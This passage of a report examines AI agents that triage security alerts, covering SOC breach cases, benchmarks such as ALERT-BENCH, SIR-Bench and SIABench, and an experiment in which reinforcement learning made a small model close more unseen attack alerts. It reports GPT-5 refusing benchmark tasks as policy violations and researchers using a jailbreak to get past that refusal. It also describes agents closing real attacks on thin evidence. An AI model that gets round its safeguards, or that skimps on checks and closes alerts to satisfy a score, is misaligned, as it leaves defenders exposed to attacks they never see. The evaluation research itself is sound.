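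Newer tools add to the load. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were classed as noise and 5.8% as genuine risks. That 5.8% is hundreds of times the 0.01% base rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, partly because a "genuine risk" can be much less serious than an attack. A centre that uses a base rate from someone else's data may therefore badly misjudge its own.

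Teams add exclusions to detection rules to reduce this load, and the exclusions accumulate and persist, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026). Counts of closed or unread alerts don't include attacks that match these exclusions.

### Warnings that analysts dismissed or left

In August 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *A Tale of Two SOCs*, an account of red team tests that it ran simultaneously, with similar methods, on a government services provider and a water utility. The red team eventually took full control of the central network at both, but the two SOCs behaved very differently.

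At the government organisation, the red team sent phishing emails from an internal address and gained access to four workstations. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* that the SOC received low- and medium-severity alerts about the intrusion but did not respond. Thousands of false positives, some with higher severity, obscured these alerts. A team that works through its queue in order of severity reaches such alerts last and may never reach them.

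Analysts did look at one of the real alerts, which concerned a server that manages software on the organisation's computers. They could not find out who owned the server and dismissed the alert as a false positive, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). This was premature closure, because failing to identify the owner is no evidence that the activity was harmless. Meanwhile, the red team was reading the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed.

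At the water utility, where the alerts were also only medium severity, analysts isolated the three affected workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. In *The perfect SOC* (O'Flaherty, 2026), Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig said the organisations had triggered similar alerts. She credited the utility's success to its approach to triage and its knowledge of normal activity.

CISA attributes the contrast to people and processes. The government organisation had several SOCs that could not see each other's data, and its analysts had little authority to act and no procedures for escalating an alert. Noise and missing information explain the dismissed alert well enough, without a target for how quickly analysts close alerts. Still, the comparison cannot isolate any one cause, because the two organisations differed in many ways. CISA also rarely publishes such tests and may have chosen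 these two because they contrasted.

The US retailer Target's failure to stop the theft of about 40 million payment card numbers in 2013 looks more like a misjudgement. A staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), found that the company's detection software had raised urgent alerts as the thieves installed their malware. The security team did not react and had not allowed the software to delete malware automatically. This reading relies on Target's later statement that its team had evaluated the activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up.

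Ireland's health service had warnings before criminals encrypted its systems on 14 May 2021. A review that the service's board commissioned from the consultancy PwC describes an email the antivirus provider sent the day before, listing unhandled threats, some a week old, on at least 16 systems. The security team asked colleagues to restart the servers. PwC found that the service had no effective means of investigating and responding to alerts across its network, so the problem was much wider than one person's triage.

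Some intrusions have little to do with triage. In another CISA test, the red team stayed on a federal agency's network for five months before telling the defenders it was there. IT Pro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the assessors blamed poor log collection and analysis, bureaucracy, and scattered teams. Changing how analysts close alerts would not fix these problems.

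A post on the Google Cloud Community site describes an unnamed SOC that optimised how fast it handled alerts and then proved helpless against a real attacker. The post attributes the failure to the speed metric, which matches the NCSC's warning exactly, but it gives no figures and no way to rule out other causes.

Breach investigators tend to examine software, procedures and staffing, and may overlook an analyst's target for how quickly to close alerts, even when it contributed to the breach. Breach reports are also a poor guide to how often careful or careless closures lead to harm, because nobody investigates the thousands of similar alerts that analysts dismissed correctly.

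### The case for fast automated closing

The unread alerts are the best argument for letting software close alerts quickly. At the pace Palo Alto Networks considers reasonable, reading the average of 4,484 alerts a day that Vectra AI reports would take 345 to 560 hours, or 43 to 70 eight-hour shifts. Few organisations can pay for that, and an attack is missed whether nobody opens its alert or an analyst closes it by mistake.

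Delay is costly as well. The water utility's analysts cut the red team's connection to the infected machines before it could spread, which they could do only because they reached the alerts within minutes. The Cloud Security Alliance practitioner uses Kingman's equation, a standard approximation from the study of queues, to keep track of a team's capacity. In simplified form it gives the average wait before anyone opens an alert:

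wait ≈ t × v × u / (1 − u)

Here t is the average time an analyst spends on an alert, u is the share of the team's working time spent on alerts, and v measures how irregular the arrivals and handling times are. If t is ten minutes and v is 1, alerts wait about 23 minutes when the team is 70% busy and 90 minutes when it is 90% busy. The practitioner warns that decision quality also drops steeply beyond about 70%, but this is an observation from experience, since the equation covers only waiting.

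If the team that is 90% busy could handle each alert in eight minutes instead of ten, it would be 72% busy and the wait would fall from 90 minutes to about 21. Saving a fifth of the handling time removes about three-quarters of the wait. This explains why managers reasonably press for faster closing. Whether the pressure does harm depends on whether analysts save the two minutes by using better tools or by skipping checks.

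An agent can avoid much of this dilemma because a company can run many copies of it at once, so other alerts need not wait while one investigation takes twenty minutes. The risk of delay is therefore a reason to buy enough capacity to start every investigation promptly, and it gives little reason to set a target that shortens each investigation.

A team that leaves some alerts unread catches s × h of the attacks, where s is the share of attack alerts it reads and h is the share of those it recognises as attacks. An agent working alone and reading every alert catches more if its recall, g, is greater than s × h.

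Suppose the team reads a random third of its alerts and recognises 90% of the attacks it reads. It catches 30% of all attacks, and an agent with 60% recall would catch twice as many. A good team chooses which alerts to read, though, and if the third it chooses contains 80% of the attacks, it catches 72%, more than the agent. At the government organisation that CISA tested, the severity ratings pushed the real alerts down the queue, so the alerts the team read may have contained almost none of the attacks.

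A centre can also give the agent only the alerts that people would never have read. The combined recall is then s × h + (1 − s) × g. With the same figures, this is 70% for the team that reads at random and 84% for the team that chooses well, both higher than people or the agent would achieve alone. The gain lasts only while analysts keep reading their own share. A manager who sees a high closure rate may be tempted to give the agent that share too, and whether the centre would then miss more attacks depends on g.

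## Benchmarks that count the attacks agents close

Benchmark researchers know which of their alerts came from an attack, so they can count how many of those an agent closes. The most detailed count so far comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They also published an agent design that corrects some of the failures they found.

### How ALERT-BENCH works

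Tsegai and colleagues started with four days of public logs from a company network under attack, with the attack events labeled. They replayed the logs in order through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM platform, whose rules raised alerts on both the attack and everyday activity. They then sampled 1,247 of these alerts, 225 of which came from the attack.

Each agent starts with one alert and no other evidence. It can look up related alerts, follow an address or user name through the logs, count alerts over time, and search for spikes or rare combinations. It then escalates or closes the alert and gives its reasons, without seeing the label. Like a tier-1 analyst, it has to decide what to look for and when it has seen enough.

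All the agents in the main comparison ran on GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They differed in how they organised its reasoning:

- Direct-Prompt reads the alert, makes up to three searches and decides.
- ReAct makes up to five searches and uses each result to choose the next.
- Self-Consistency runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
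- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, writes questions that would check its verdict, answers them and revises.

Direct-Prompt did best, and it still closed 91 of the 225 attack alerts, or 40.4%. Self-Consistency closed 54.2% and CoVe 70.2%.

Direct-Prompt's published scores imply that it raised only one false alarm, which makes its accuracy (134 + 1,021) / 1,247, or 92.6%. A vendor could truthfully advertise "93% accuracy" for this agent even though it closes two in five attack alerts. An agent that closed every alert would be 82.0% accurate.

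The more elaborate methods cost more and did worse. CoVe processed 33,438 tokens (short pieces of text) per alert, against 5,075 for Direct-Prompt.

The methods often missed different attacks. Only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all five, so a centre that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught the other 199, but it would also have raised 143 false alarms. Self-Consistency instead takes the majority verdict of its investigations, so it can miss an attack that was correctly identified in one investigation but not in two others.

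### When a search finds nothing

Many searches returned no records, and the agents tended to close the alert when that happened. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned anything, but 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

A search that finds nothing new is evidence of safety only if an attack would probably have left more to find. In a directory scan, for example, an attacker's program requests many guessed page names, often only once each. An agent that searches for one of those names may find only the original alert, just as it would if an employee had mistyped an address.

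Across the five methods, the agents made 1,148 closures after retrieving nothing, and 937 of them (81.6%) were correct. In the whole sample, 82.0% of alerts were harmless, so these closures were no more likely to be correct than closing alerts at random. Closures were correct about 91% of the time when at least one search had returned something.

A centre might not notice the problem for a long time, because attacks are so rare in a real queue that nearly all such closures would be correct.

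These figures show a correlation, and some attacks may both leave few traces and be hard to recognise. But one comparison suggests that the searches themselves matter. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct retrieved records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79, so they judged what they found similarly. ReAct found no records much more often, which helps explain why it missed more attacks overall despite its larger search allowance.

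### Reviewing a verdict and working harder before closing

Having the agent check its own work made both self-reviewing methods less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts during its review but made 79 correct ones wrong. CoVe corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong.

Self-Refine's review mostly switched the agent's decisions from closing alerts to escalating them, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. CoVe's review instead made the agent miss more attacks, cutting the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new records, so it had reinterpreted the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still visible.

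The agents also did not investigate more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. For every method, the average number of searches before the two decisions differed by at most 25%. Four of the five methods had fewer successful searches before closing. ReAct, for instance, averaged 0.92 before closing and 1.24 before escalating. A centre would want more thorough investigation before closing, since a closure may be final.

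### AIDA, an agent with a higher bar for closing

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) around these findings. It divides the work among three language-model roles and one ordinary program:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. The Executor, which contains no language model, runs them and records whether each one returned records, found nothing or failed.
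2. The Strategist commits to a verdict and cites the evidence for it. If it has used up its searches, it must commit anyway.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for missing evidence that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge, then either decides the case or names the missing evidence and orders another round. A case can run for three rounds.

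The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can close one if it has evidence that explains the activity as harmless, or if the investigation is complete enough to justify closing. A search that finds nothing is recorded as an open question.

In one case, the Strategist classified seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes as an attack, with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

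On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA closed only 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a false-negative rate of 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 10.8% for Direct-Prompt. The extra escalations were mostly justified, since attacks made up 18.0% of the sample and 218 of AIDA's 230 escalations were real attacks. AIDA ran an average of 4.79 searches before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one.

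AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert and Direct-Prompt under 2 cents. In this sample, the extra cost comes to roughly $1.40 for each additional attack alert caught. If only 0.01% of alerts were attacks, the same difference in recall would cost about $2,500 per additional attack alert, because the centre also pays to process the harmless alerts.

### Which part of AIDA prevented the misses

The Adversary and the Judge are the most distinctive parts of AIDA, but they did not reduce the number of attacks it missed. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. It never escalated an attack that the Strategist would have closed, and it never ordered a second round. Without the Judge's corrections, AIDA would have caught the same 218 attack alerts but raised 43 false alarms instead of 12.

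A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues removed roles from AIDA and reran it on 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54, the same number as the full system, but it raised five false alarms while the full system raised one. When they let the Adversary make the final decision, it caught 51 and raised nine false alarms.

The low miss rate therefore seems to come from the Strategist, the Executor's record-keeping or both. The Strategist's instructions are to treat a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm, to try different searches when the first ones find little, and to lean towards escalating if the alert itself shows signs of an attacker's tool. This resembles the cautious reward scheme described earlier, but works through instructions instead of training.

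Tsegai and colleagues do not report testing the five original methods with these instructions, so the separate effects of AIDA's wording and structure are unknown. This distinction matters to a centre on a tight budget because the Strategist alone used about a fifth as many tokens as the full system.

The choice of model also made a large difference. On the 300-alert subset, AIDA's results with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, matched its results with GPT-4.1. With Llama 3.1 8B, it closed 91% of the attack alerts. With Gemma4 31B, it closed none of them but raised 31 false alarms.

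### How far the ALERT-BENCH figures carry

Two kinds of web scan account for 220 of the 225 attack alerts. The attacker guessed page names in one and probed WordPress, a common website system, for weaknesses in the other. AIDA's entire gain over Direct-Prompt, 84 alerts, came from these scans. Each agent caught one of the other five alerts, which came from a scan of network services and from an attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine.

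Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, as Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge. Of the seven attack alerts AIDA missed in the whole test, three were identical to log lines from harmless activity, apart from the time and process number. Even so, the test gives little reason to expect AIDA to catch 97% of the quieter steps that follow a scan. AIDA's developers also refined its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, and those instructions give specific advice about scans.

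The 40.4% miss rate may also look worse than it is because a single scan sets off dozens of alerts, and an analyst who receives one of them can find the rest. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from the page-guessing scan and 47 of the 94 from the WordPress scan, so a centre using it would have learned of both. A miss does more harm when an attack step raises only one or two alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues also tried AIDA on a second recording from the same collection, with a wider range of attack steps, including password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 were attacks. AIDA caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. It missed the other because the Strategist searched for a page name that occurred only once in a scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge relied on that same inadequate search and accepted the Strategist's verdict.

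### SIR-Bench and the agent that escalates when unsure

In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) report a miss rate of only 2.9% for an agent without anything like AIDA's contest between roles. They work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), and the agent is an in-house one that runs on an unnamed frontier model. They took 129 patterns from anonymised incident records, built cloud environments, and carried out the attack steps in them from an outside machine so that the logs contained real traces. They also staged harmless activity that looked suspicious, such as an administrator's legitimate changes.

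The result was 794 cases, made up of 475 attacks and 319 false alarms. Averaged over ten runs, the agent caught 461 of the attacks (97.1%) and correctly rejected 234 of the false alarms (73.4%).

Begimher and colleagues also tested for what they call alert parroting, in which an agent repeats the alert's contents and adds a verdict. Security engineers listed the facts that an investigator could learn only by searching, and the agent found 41.9% of them in the attack cases. Evidently, the agent could reach the right verdict without finding most of what had happened. The depth figures should be read with some caution because the breakdown by attack type does not match the totals. For instance, the share of cases with five or more new findings is higher overall than in any single category.

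When evidence was scarce in the malicious-file cases, the agent usually escalated, whereas the agents on ALERT-BENCH usually closed alerts when they had little evidence. This agent could read only the cloud account's activity log, which does not record what programs do inside a machine. It uncovered 18% of the findings in these cases and rejected 47.8% of the false alarms, but caught 96.3% of the attacks.

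Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with tier-2 analysts, who they say typically catch 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. Those ranges come from operational data rather than the same 794 cases, so they do not establish that the agent would beat the analysts in a direct comparison.

### SIABench and its five attacks

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a benchmark called SIABench. Its triage part has 135 alerts from two public collections of network traffic. The agent receives each alert with a file of the surrounding traffic, which it can examine with standard tools.

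The first set was half attacks and half false alarms. GPT-5 caught 48 of the 50 attacks and mistook no false alarms for attacks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught all 50 attacks but mistook four false alarms for attacks. GPT-5 had rejected some of the benchmark's tasks as policy violations, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, to make it finish them. A centre using GPT-5 without a jailbreak could run into such refusals.

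The second set has 30 false alarms and only five attacks. Each of the four models in the triage test missed one attack, a miss rate of 20%. With so few attacks, a 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 38% to 96%. Accuracy is again misleading. GPT-5 scored 97.1% despite its one miss, and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 85.7%, the same as an agent would get by closing all 35 alerts.

### Two tests that say little about misses

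*CORTEX* describes a system in which several agents follow procedures for particular kinds of alert and a final agent combines their findings. The system escalates an alert if any procedure calls for it. On records from working security operations centres, its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. F1 combines precision and recall, so a higher score does not show how many attacks the system closed. The paper lists recall among its measures but leaves it out of its results tables.

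The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but it is unclear what the rate measures. The paper defines it as "computed on non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth". Read literally, that describes alerts the system wrongly closed, but the paper presents the drop as a reduction in false alarms.

Some of the system's rules also favour closing alerts. It files an alert with insufficient evidence under "non-actionable", whereas AIDA would record an open question. It treats a malicious PowerShell command as actionable only if the user is an administrator, even though an attacker can do damage from an ordinary account. With the extra agents, the system took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, so a strict time target would have counted against the better-scoring system.

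*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* includes a demonstration in which a small language model and a set of fixed rules each triaged the same six invented alerts. The model had a recall of 1.00, compared with 0.75 for the rules, and a simulated mean time to triage of 6 minutes, compared with 7.5. With only six alerts, a recall of 0.75 means that the rules caught three of four attacks, so the model caught just one more. Speed and recall improved together here, but the test is too small to show whether they usually do.

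### Why the scores differ

A centre choosing an agent might conclude from these benchmarks that agents miss anywhere from none to 70% of attacks. Much of that range comes from the design of the tests:

| Test and agent | Alerts | Share that are attacks | Evidence | Attack alerts closed | Accuracy | Accuracy of closing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt with GPT-4.1 | 1,247 | 18.0% | Agent must search | 40.4% | 92.6% | 82.0% |
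| ALERT-BENCH, AIDA with GPT-4.1 | 1,247 | 18.0% | Agent must search | 3.1% | 98.5% | 82.0% |
| SIR-Bench, AWS agent | 794 | 59.8% | Agent must search | 2.9% | 87.5% | 40.2% |
| SIABench, first set, GPT-5 | 100 | 50.0% | Traffic file supplied | 4.0% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| SIABench, second set, GPT-5 | 35 | 14.3% | Traffic file supplied | 20.0% | 97.1% | 85.7% |
| Six-alert test, small model | 6 | 66.7% | Background supplied | 0% | 100% | 33.3% |

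Direct-Prompt has a higher accuracy than the AWS agent, even though it closed 40.4% of attack alerts and the AWS agent closed 2.9%. This is because attacks make up a different share of the alerts in each agent's test. If the AWS agent kept its rates of closing attack and benign alerts on ALERT-BENCH's mix, its accuracy would drop to about 78%, less than an agent would score by closing every alert.

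Attacks make up a far smaller share of real queues than of any of these tests. In a queue of a million alerts that includes 100 attacks, an agent with AIDA's rates would catch about 97 of them and raise nearly 12,000 false alarms. One with the AWS agent's rates would also catch about 97, but raise about 266,000 false alarms. A centre could not review that many, and its managers would soon press for the agent to close more alerts. A miss rate from a benchmark full of attacks is therefore of little use unless the agent's false-alarm rate would be manageable in a real queue.

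The benchmarks also differ in the evidence they supply. SIABench provides the relevant traffic with the alert, so an agent cannot fail by searching the wrong logs, which was one of the main ways to fail on ALERT-BENCH. ALERT-BENCH therefore tests whether an agent can find evidence as well as read it. The models tested also differ, so we can't tell from these results how much of GPT-5's better score comes from the easier task.

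Scoring rules then change the ranking. Begimher and colleagues weight detection nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms. Let D be the share of attacks caught and R the share of false alarms rejected. The score is:

F = 10DR / (9R + D)

The paper prints the formula with D and R swapped in the denominator, but the version here reproduces the paper's results. The AWS agent scores 0.94. By the same formula, AIDA would score 0.97 and Direct-Prompt would score 0.62, which is a much clearer warning about Direct-Prompt than its 92.6% accuracy. An agent that closes every alert scores zero, as does one that escalates every alert.

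### What is known about newer models

None of the miss rates above comes from a model released in late 2026, and models have improved quickly. SIABench also includes 229 questions about 25 longer incident investigations, and Jajodia and colleagues recorded how often each model gave up on them. GPT-4o abandoned 25.8% of the questions, typically after four or five failed attempts. GPT-5 abandoned 0.4% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 1.6%, and both tended to try other approaches first.

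Agents may be more persistent when they have a definite question to answer. Security Today (2026) reports on a benchmark in which models search logs for malicious events without knowing how many there are. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found only about 2% of the events and often stopped early, as if the work were finished. Triage falls between the two tasks, since the alert gives the agent a place to start but no list of questions.

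A newer model may also act too soon. In *OpenSec* (2026), a test of agents that can isolate machines and block accounts, GPT-5.2 began containment at the fourth step, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated for 70% of the episode before acting. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models in a simulated company, where they closed a third to a half of the alerts that showed an attack.

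Elastic, which sells a SIEM platform, keeps more current scores in a regularly updated comparison of more than two dozen models. Each model handles 21 requests about one staged intrusion, and the graders check which tools it used. An answer without the necessary tool calls can score at most 6 out of 10, however convincing it sounds. This would expose an agent that declares a file clean without looking it up. But the triage requests all concern that one intrusion, so the scores do not measure how often a model closes an attack among harmless alerts.

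### Early closing without a closure target

Tsegai and colleagues did not train the ALERT-BENCH agents for the task, and gave them no closure quota or reward for speed. They limited the number of searches, but every method stayed below its limit on average, so the limits do not explain most of the early closing. The agents closed attack alerts because they searched badly or misread what they found, which is error rather than metric gaming in the terms used earlier.

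A closure target would make missed attacks harder to see. Self-Consistency closed 91.5% of all alerts, Direct-Prompt 89.2% and AIDA 81.6%. A buyer who ranked the three by closure rate would put them in exactly the wrong order and pay for Self-Consistency, which missed 54.2% of the attack alerts. Its mistakes would have raised its ranking even if nobody had trained or told it to close more alerts.

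The comparison described earlier, with and without a reward for closing alerts, could show whether a target also causes additional misses. ALERT-BENCH would suit this comparison well because it records every search.

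## What training for a score does to closing decisions

Jérémy Canale ran an experiment close to this comparison for *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (November 2026). Canale took a small language model already trained to triage on labelled alerts, trained it further with a reward, and counted the attack alerts it closed before and after. The reward was for correct verdicts and had no term for speed or closure rate, but the model still closed more attacks of the kinds it had not seen in training.

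### A simulated company with known attacks

Outsiders cannot study a large technology company's security logs, so Canale built a simulated company modelled on the systems Google has described in public papers. The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 devices, as well as 16 internal applications and 23 services running on 166 machines. It records about 415,000 events a day across 35 kinds of logs.

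A program adds attacks of 26 types to the ordinary activity. In one, somebody uses "break-glass" access, which is reserved for emergencies, when there is no emergency. In others, an unknown device connects as an employee, or a service starts sending data to a new destination. The program also adds harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as nightly backups and engineers using break-glass access during a real outage. It labels every event, so Canale could tell which closed alerts were attacks. Each simulated period is a "world", and a new random seed produces a new one.

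Conventional software handles most of the data before any of it reaches the language model. In the first experiment, detection rules and statistical baselines reduced about 422,500 events a day to 4,700 signals. Another program combined the signals about each person, device or service into a risk score and raised an alert when the score was high enough, which happened about 85 times a day.

The language model received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as an employee's role and usual working hours. It output a verdict of "malicious", "needs review" or "benign", along with its confidence. A "benign" verdict with a confidence of at least 0.7 closed the alert. The model was given its evidence, whereas the agents on ALERT-BENCH had to search for theirs, so most of its mistakes came from how it assessed that evidence.

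### Closed alerts and lost attacks

An attack often raises several alerts, such as one about a stolen account and another about the intruder's laptop, and an analyst can still find the attack if one alert stays open. Canale therefore counts closed attack alerts separately from lost attack cases. A case is lost when the attack raised at least one alert and none remain open after triage.

The first test used a two-day world with 73 attacks. The detection software raised alerts about 39 of them, so those were the only ones triage could lose. Canale tried two off-the-shelf Google models, Gemini 4 and the smaller and cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. The closure rates below follow from the published counts:

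| | No model | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching analysts per day | 32.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Closure rate | | 71% | 62% |
| Attack alerts closed | | 31 of 59 (53%) | 21 of 59 (36%) |
| Detected attack cases lost | | 17 of 39 (44%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms but left a large share of the detected attacks without any alert. Canale had not trained either model to close alerts, so these losses are errors, not metric gaming. But a buyer who compared closure rates and false alarms would choose flash-lite, which lost five more attacks than Gemini 4.

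Neither model ever cited an event that was missing from the alert, so invented evidence was not the cause. Missing background did matter, since flash-lite caught 21% of all the attacks without the tables of roles, teams and working hours, instead of 30%, with no change in false alarms. Giving Gemini 4 tools to investigate with cut its lost cases from 12 to 9 but raised its false alarms to 9.3 a day.

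Canale also simulated the response to these 73 attacks. When people reviewed every alert, they contained 32 attacks, with a median response time of 28.7 minutes. In the automated version, software isolated a machine or account on a confident "malicious" verdict and closed the alert on a "benign" one. This version contained 17 attacks, with a median response time of 8.9 minutes, and reduced the alerts people had to review from 76 a day to 6. The simulation relies on assumed human delays, but the example shows how the median response time can improve by two-thirds while the number of contained attacks falls by almost half, because the median excludes missed attacks.

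### Training a small model for triage

For the training experiment, Canale used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with four billion parameters that a company can run on its own hardware. Before training, the model closed 84% of the attack alerts in three test worlds.

The first stage was supervised tuning, which trains the model on alerts paired with their correct answers to make those answers more likely. One pass through all the examples is an epoch. Canale used 1,208 alerts from ten worlds, 57% of them about attacks.

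The second stage was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model generated eight answers to each alert, and a program scored each one. Training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The model was never shown a correct answer in this stage, so what it learned depended on the scoring.

Most of the score came from the verdict:

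| Verdict | Reward if the alert is an attack | Reward if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | +1 | −0.5 |
| "Needs review" | +0.5 | 0 |
| "Benign" (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |

Two smaller terms in the score depended on the evidence the model cited. It lost up to one point for events that were not in the alert and gained up to half a point for events that belonged to the attack.

This looks like a sensible scheme. Closing an attack is the worst possible outcome, and asking for a review never loses points. But the break-even rule from earlier shows how much risk it tolerates. Closing a harmless alert earns one point more than sending it to review, and closing an attack earns 1.5 points less, so closing pays more than a review when

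p < 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.4

where p is again the probability that the alert is an attack. That is well above the 25% of the invented closure-driven scheme.

The scheme also makes "needs review" the best answer only when p is between 40% and 50%, although an analyst would want to see many alerts well below that range. The expected rewards are 1 − 2p for "benign", 0.5p for "needs review" and 1.5p − 0.5 for "malicious".

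### Attack types the model had never seen

Reinforcement learning helped when the training data included every attack type. In the test worlds, the supervised model closed 27% of the attack alerts, the same model after GRPO closed 16%, and Flash-lite closed 45%. From these results alone, a developer would have concluded that the reward worked.

Canale then repeated the training without ten of the 26 attack types. These are held-out attack types, which show how a model handles attacks it has not learned from. Four of the ten types raised alerts that reached triage, 83 alerts in all. The table gives the share of alerts each version closed:

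| Training | Held-out attack types | Familiar attack types | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one epoch | 36% | 11% | 89% |
| Supervised, two epochs | 13% | 2% | 89% |
| One epoch, then GRPO, run 1 | 86% | 34% | 99% |
| One epoch, then GRPO, run 2 | 57% | 14% | 95% |
| One epoch, then GRPO, run 3 | 67% | 17% | 94% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the supervised model | 71% | 17% | 95% |
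| GRPO run 2 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 43% | 14% | 96% |
| GRPO run 3 with a five-fold penalty for closing an attack | 70% | 18% | 96% |

The supervised model closed 36% of held-out attacks, and all six GRPO runs that started from it closed more, between 43% and 86%. They also closed more of the familiar attacks and more of the false alarms. So GRPO had made the model more likely to close alerts of every kind, rather than trading skill on unfamiliar attacks for skill on familiar ones. This did the most damage on attacks the model had not learned to recognise.

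A second supervised epoch cut closures of held-out attacks from 36% to 13% and left the false-alarm figure almost unchanged, so it is unlikely that just any extra training would have had this effect.

In a real queue, where almost all alerts are harmless, the first GRPO run would score about 99% on accuracy and the two-epoch model about 89%, even though the GRPO model closed more than six times as many held-out attacks.

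Of the 83 held-out alerts, 56 concern break-glass access without an emergency, so the held-out result is narrower than the total suggests. The model closed 25 of these 56 after one supervised epoch, 10 after two, and between 41 and 55 after GRPO with the original penalty. The experiment mostly shows that six training runs made one model worse at recognising one kind of misuse. That misuse closely resembles legitimate emergency work, so it is a fair test of premature closure, but other held-out types might give a different figure.

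Canale hypothesizes that GRPO taught the model to close alerts below the 40% break-even point, and that the model gave unfamiliar attacks the lowest probabilities. The run that included every attack type fits this hypothesis only with an extra assumption, because GRPO reduced closures in that run from 27% to 16%. The assumption may be that the reward moves the model towards a certain readiness to close, whether it starts above or below that level. In the held-out experiment, closures of familiar attacks rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%, a range that includes 16%. One run in which closures fell is too little evidence to confirm that assumption.

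### Why a five-fold penalty had little effect

Penalizing the closing of an attack more heavily had mixed results. Canale raised the penalty from 1 to 5, which lowers the break-even probability to 1 / (1 + 5.5), or about 15%, and repeated two of the runs. The share of held-out attacks that were closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 67% to 70% in the other.

Part of the reason is the way GRPO compares answers. It does not use the reward directly. It converts each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far the answer lies from the average of its group:

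advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers an alert about an attack eight times, with seven reviews and one closure. Leaving out the points for citations, the two penalties give:

| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each review | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward for the closure | −1 | −5 |
| Group mean | 0.31 | −0.19 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.53 | 1.94 |
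| Advantage of the closure | −2.47 | −2.47 |

When a group contains only two different rewards, the larger penalty moves the closure further from the mean but increases the standard deviation by the same factor, so the size of the gap between the rewards cancels out. The larger penalty makes a difference only in groups with three or more different rewards.

The same arithmetic applies to harmless alerts. If one answer in eight closes a harmless alert and the others ask for a review, the closure's advantage is +2.47, so training encourages closing the harmless alert as strongly as it discourages closing the attack. If every group had this split and the model could not tell harmless alerts from attacks, it would learn to close them all as long as more than half were harmless. The effective break-even probability would be 50%, whether the developer had set the penalty at 1, 5 or 99.

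Training with GRPO on a reward taken from a cost calculation can erase the ratio of costs that should determine whether the agent closes an alert. Subtracting the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve that ratio, and showing the model attack alerts more often would roughly preserve it. Canale tested neither method, and suggests changing which outcome the reward favours rather than how much a closure costs.

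Each run also learned from only 18 to 39 of its 320 groups of eight answers. The model learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward, and after supervised tuning this was usually the case. The small number of useful groups may explain why the runs vary so much, and it makes two runs with the larger penalty a weak test.

### Rewards that pay for something other than the verdict

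Other triage researchers have had better results from reinforcement learning or have designed the reward differently. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) reports a good result with PPO, another algorithm, and suggests that the fit between the reward and the task mattered more than special corrections to keep the learning cautious. This is compatible with Canale's finding, since all six GRPO runs used rewards that favored closing alerts even at fairly high risk.

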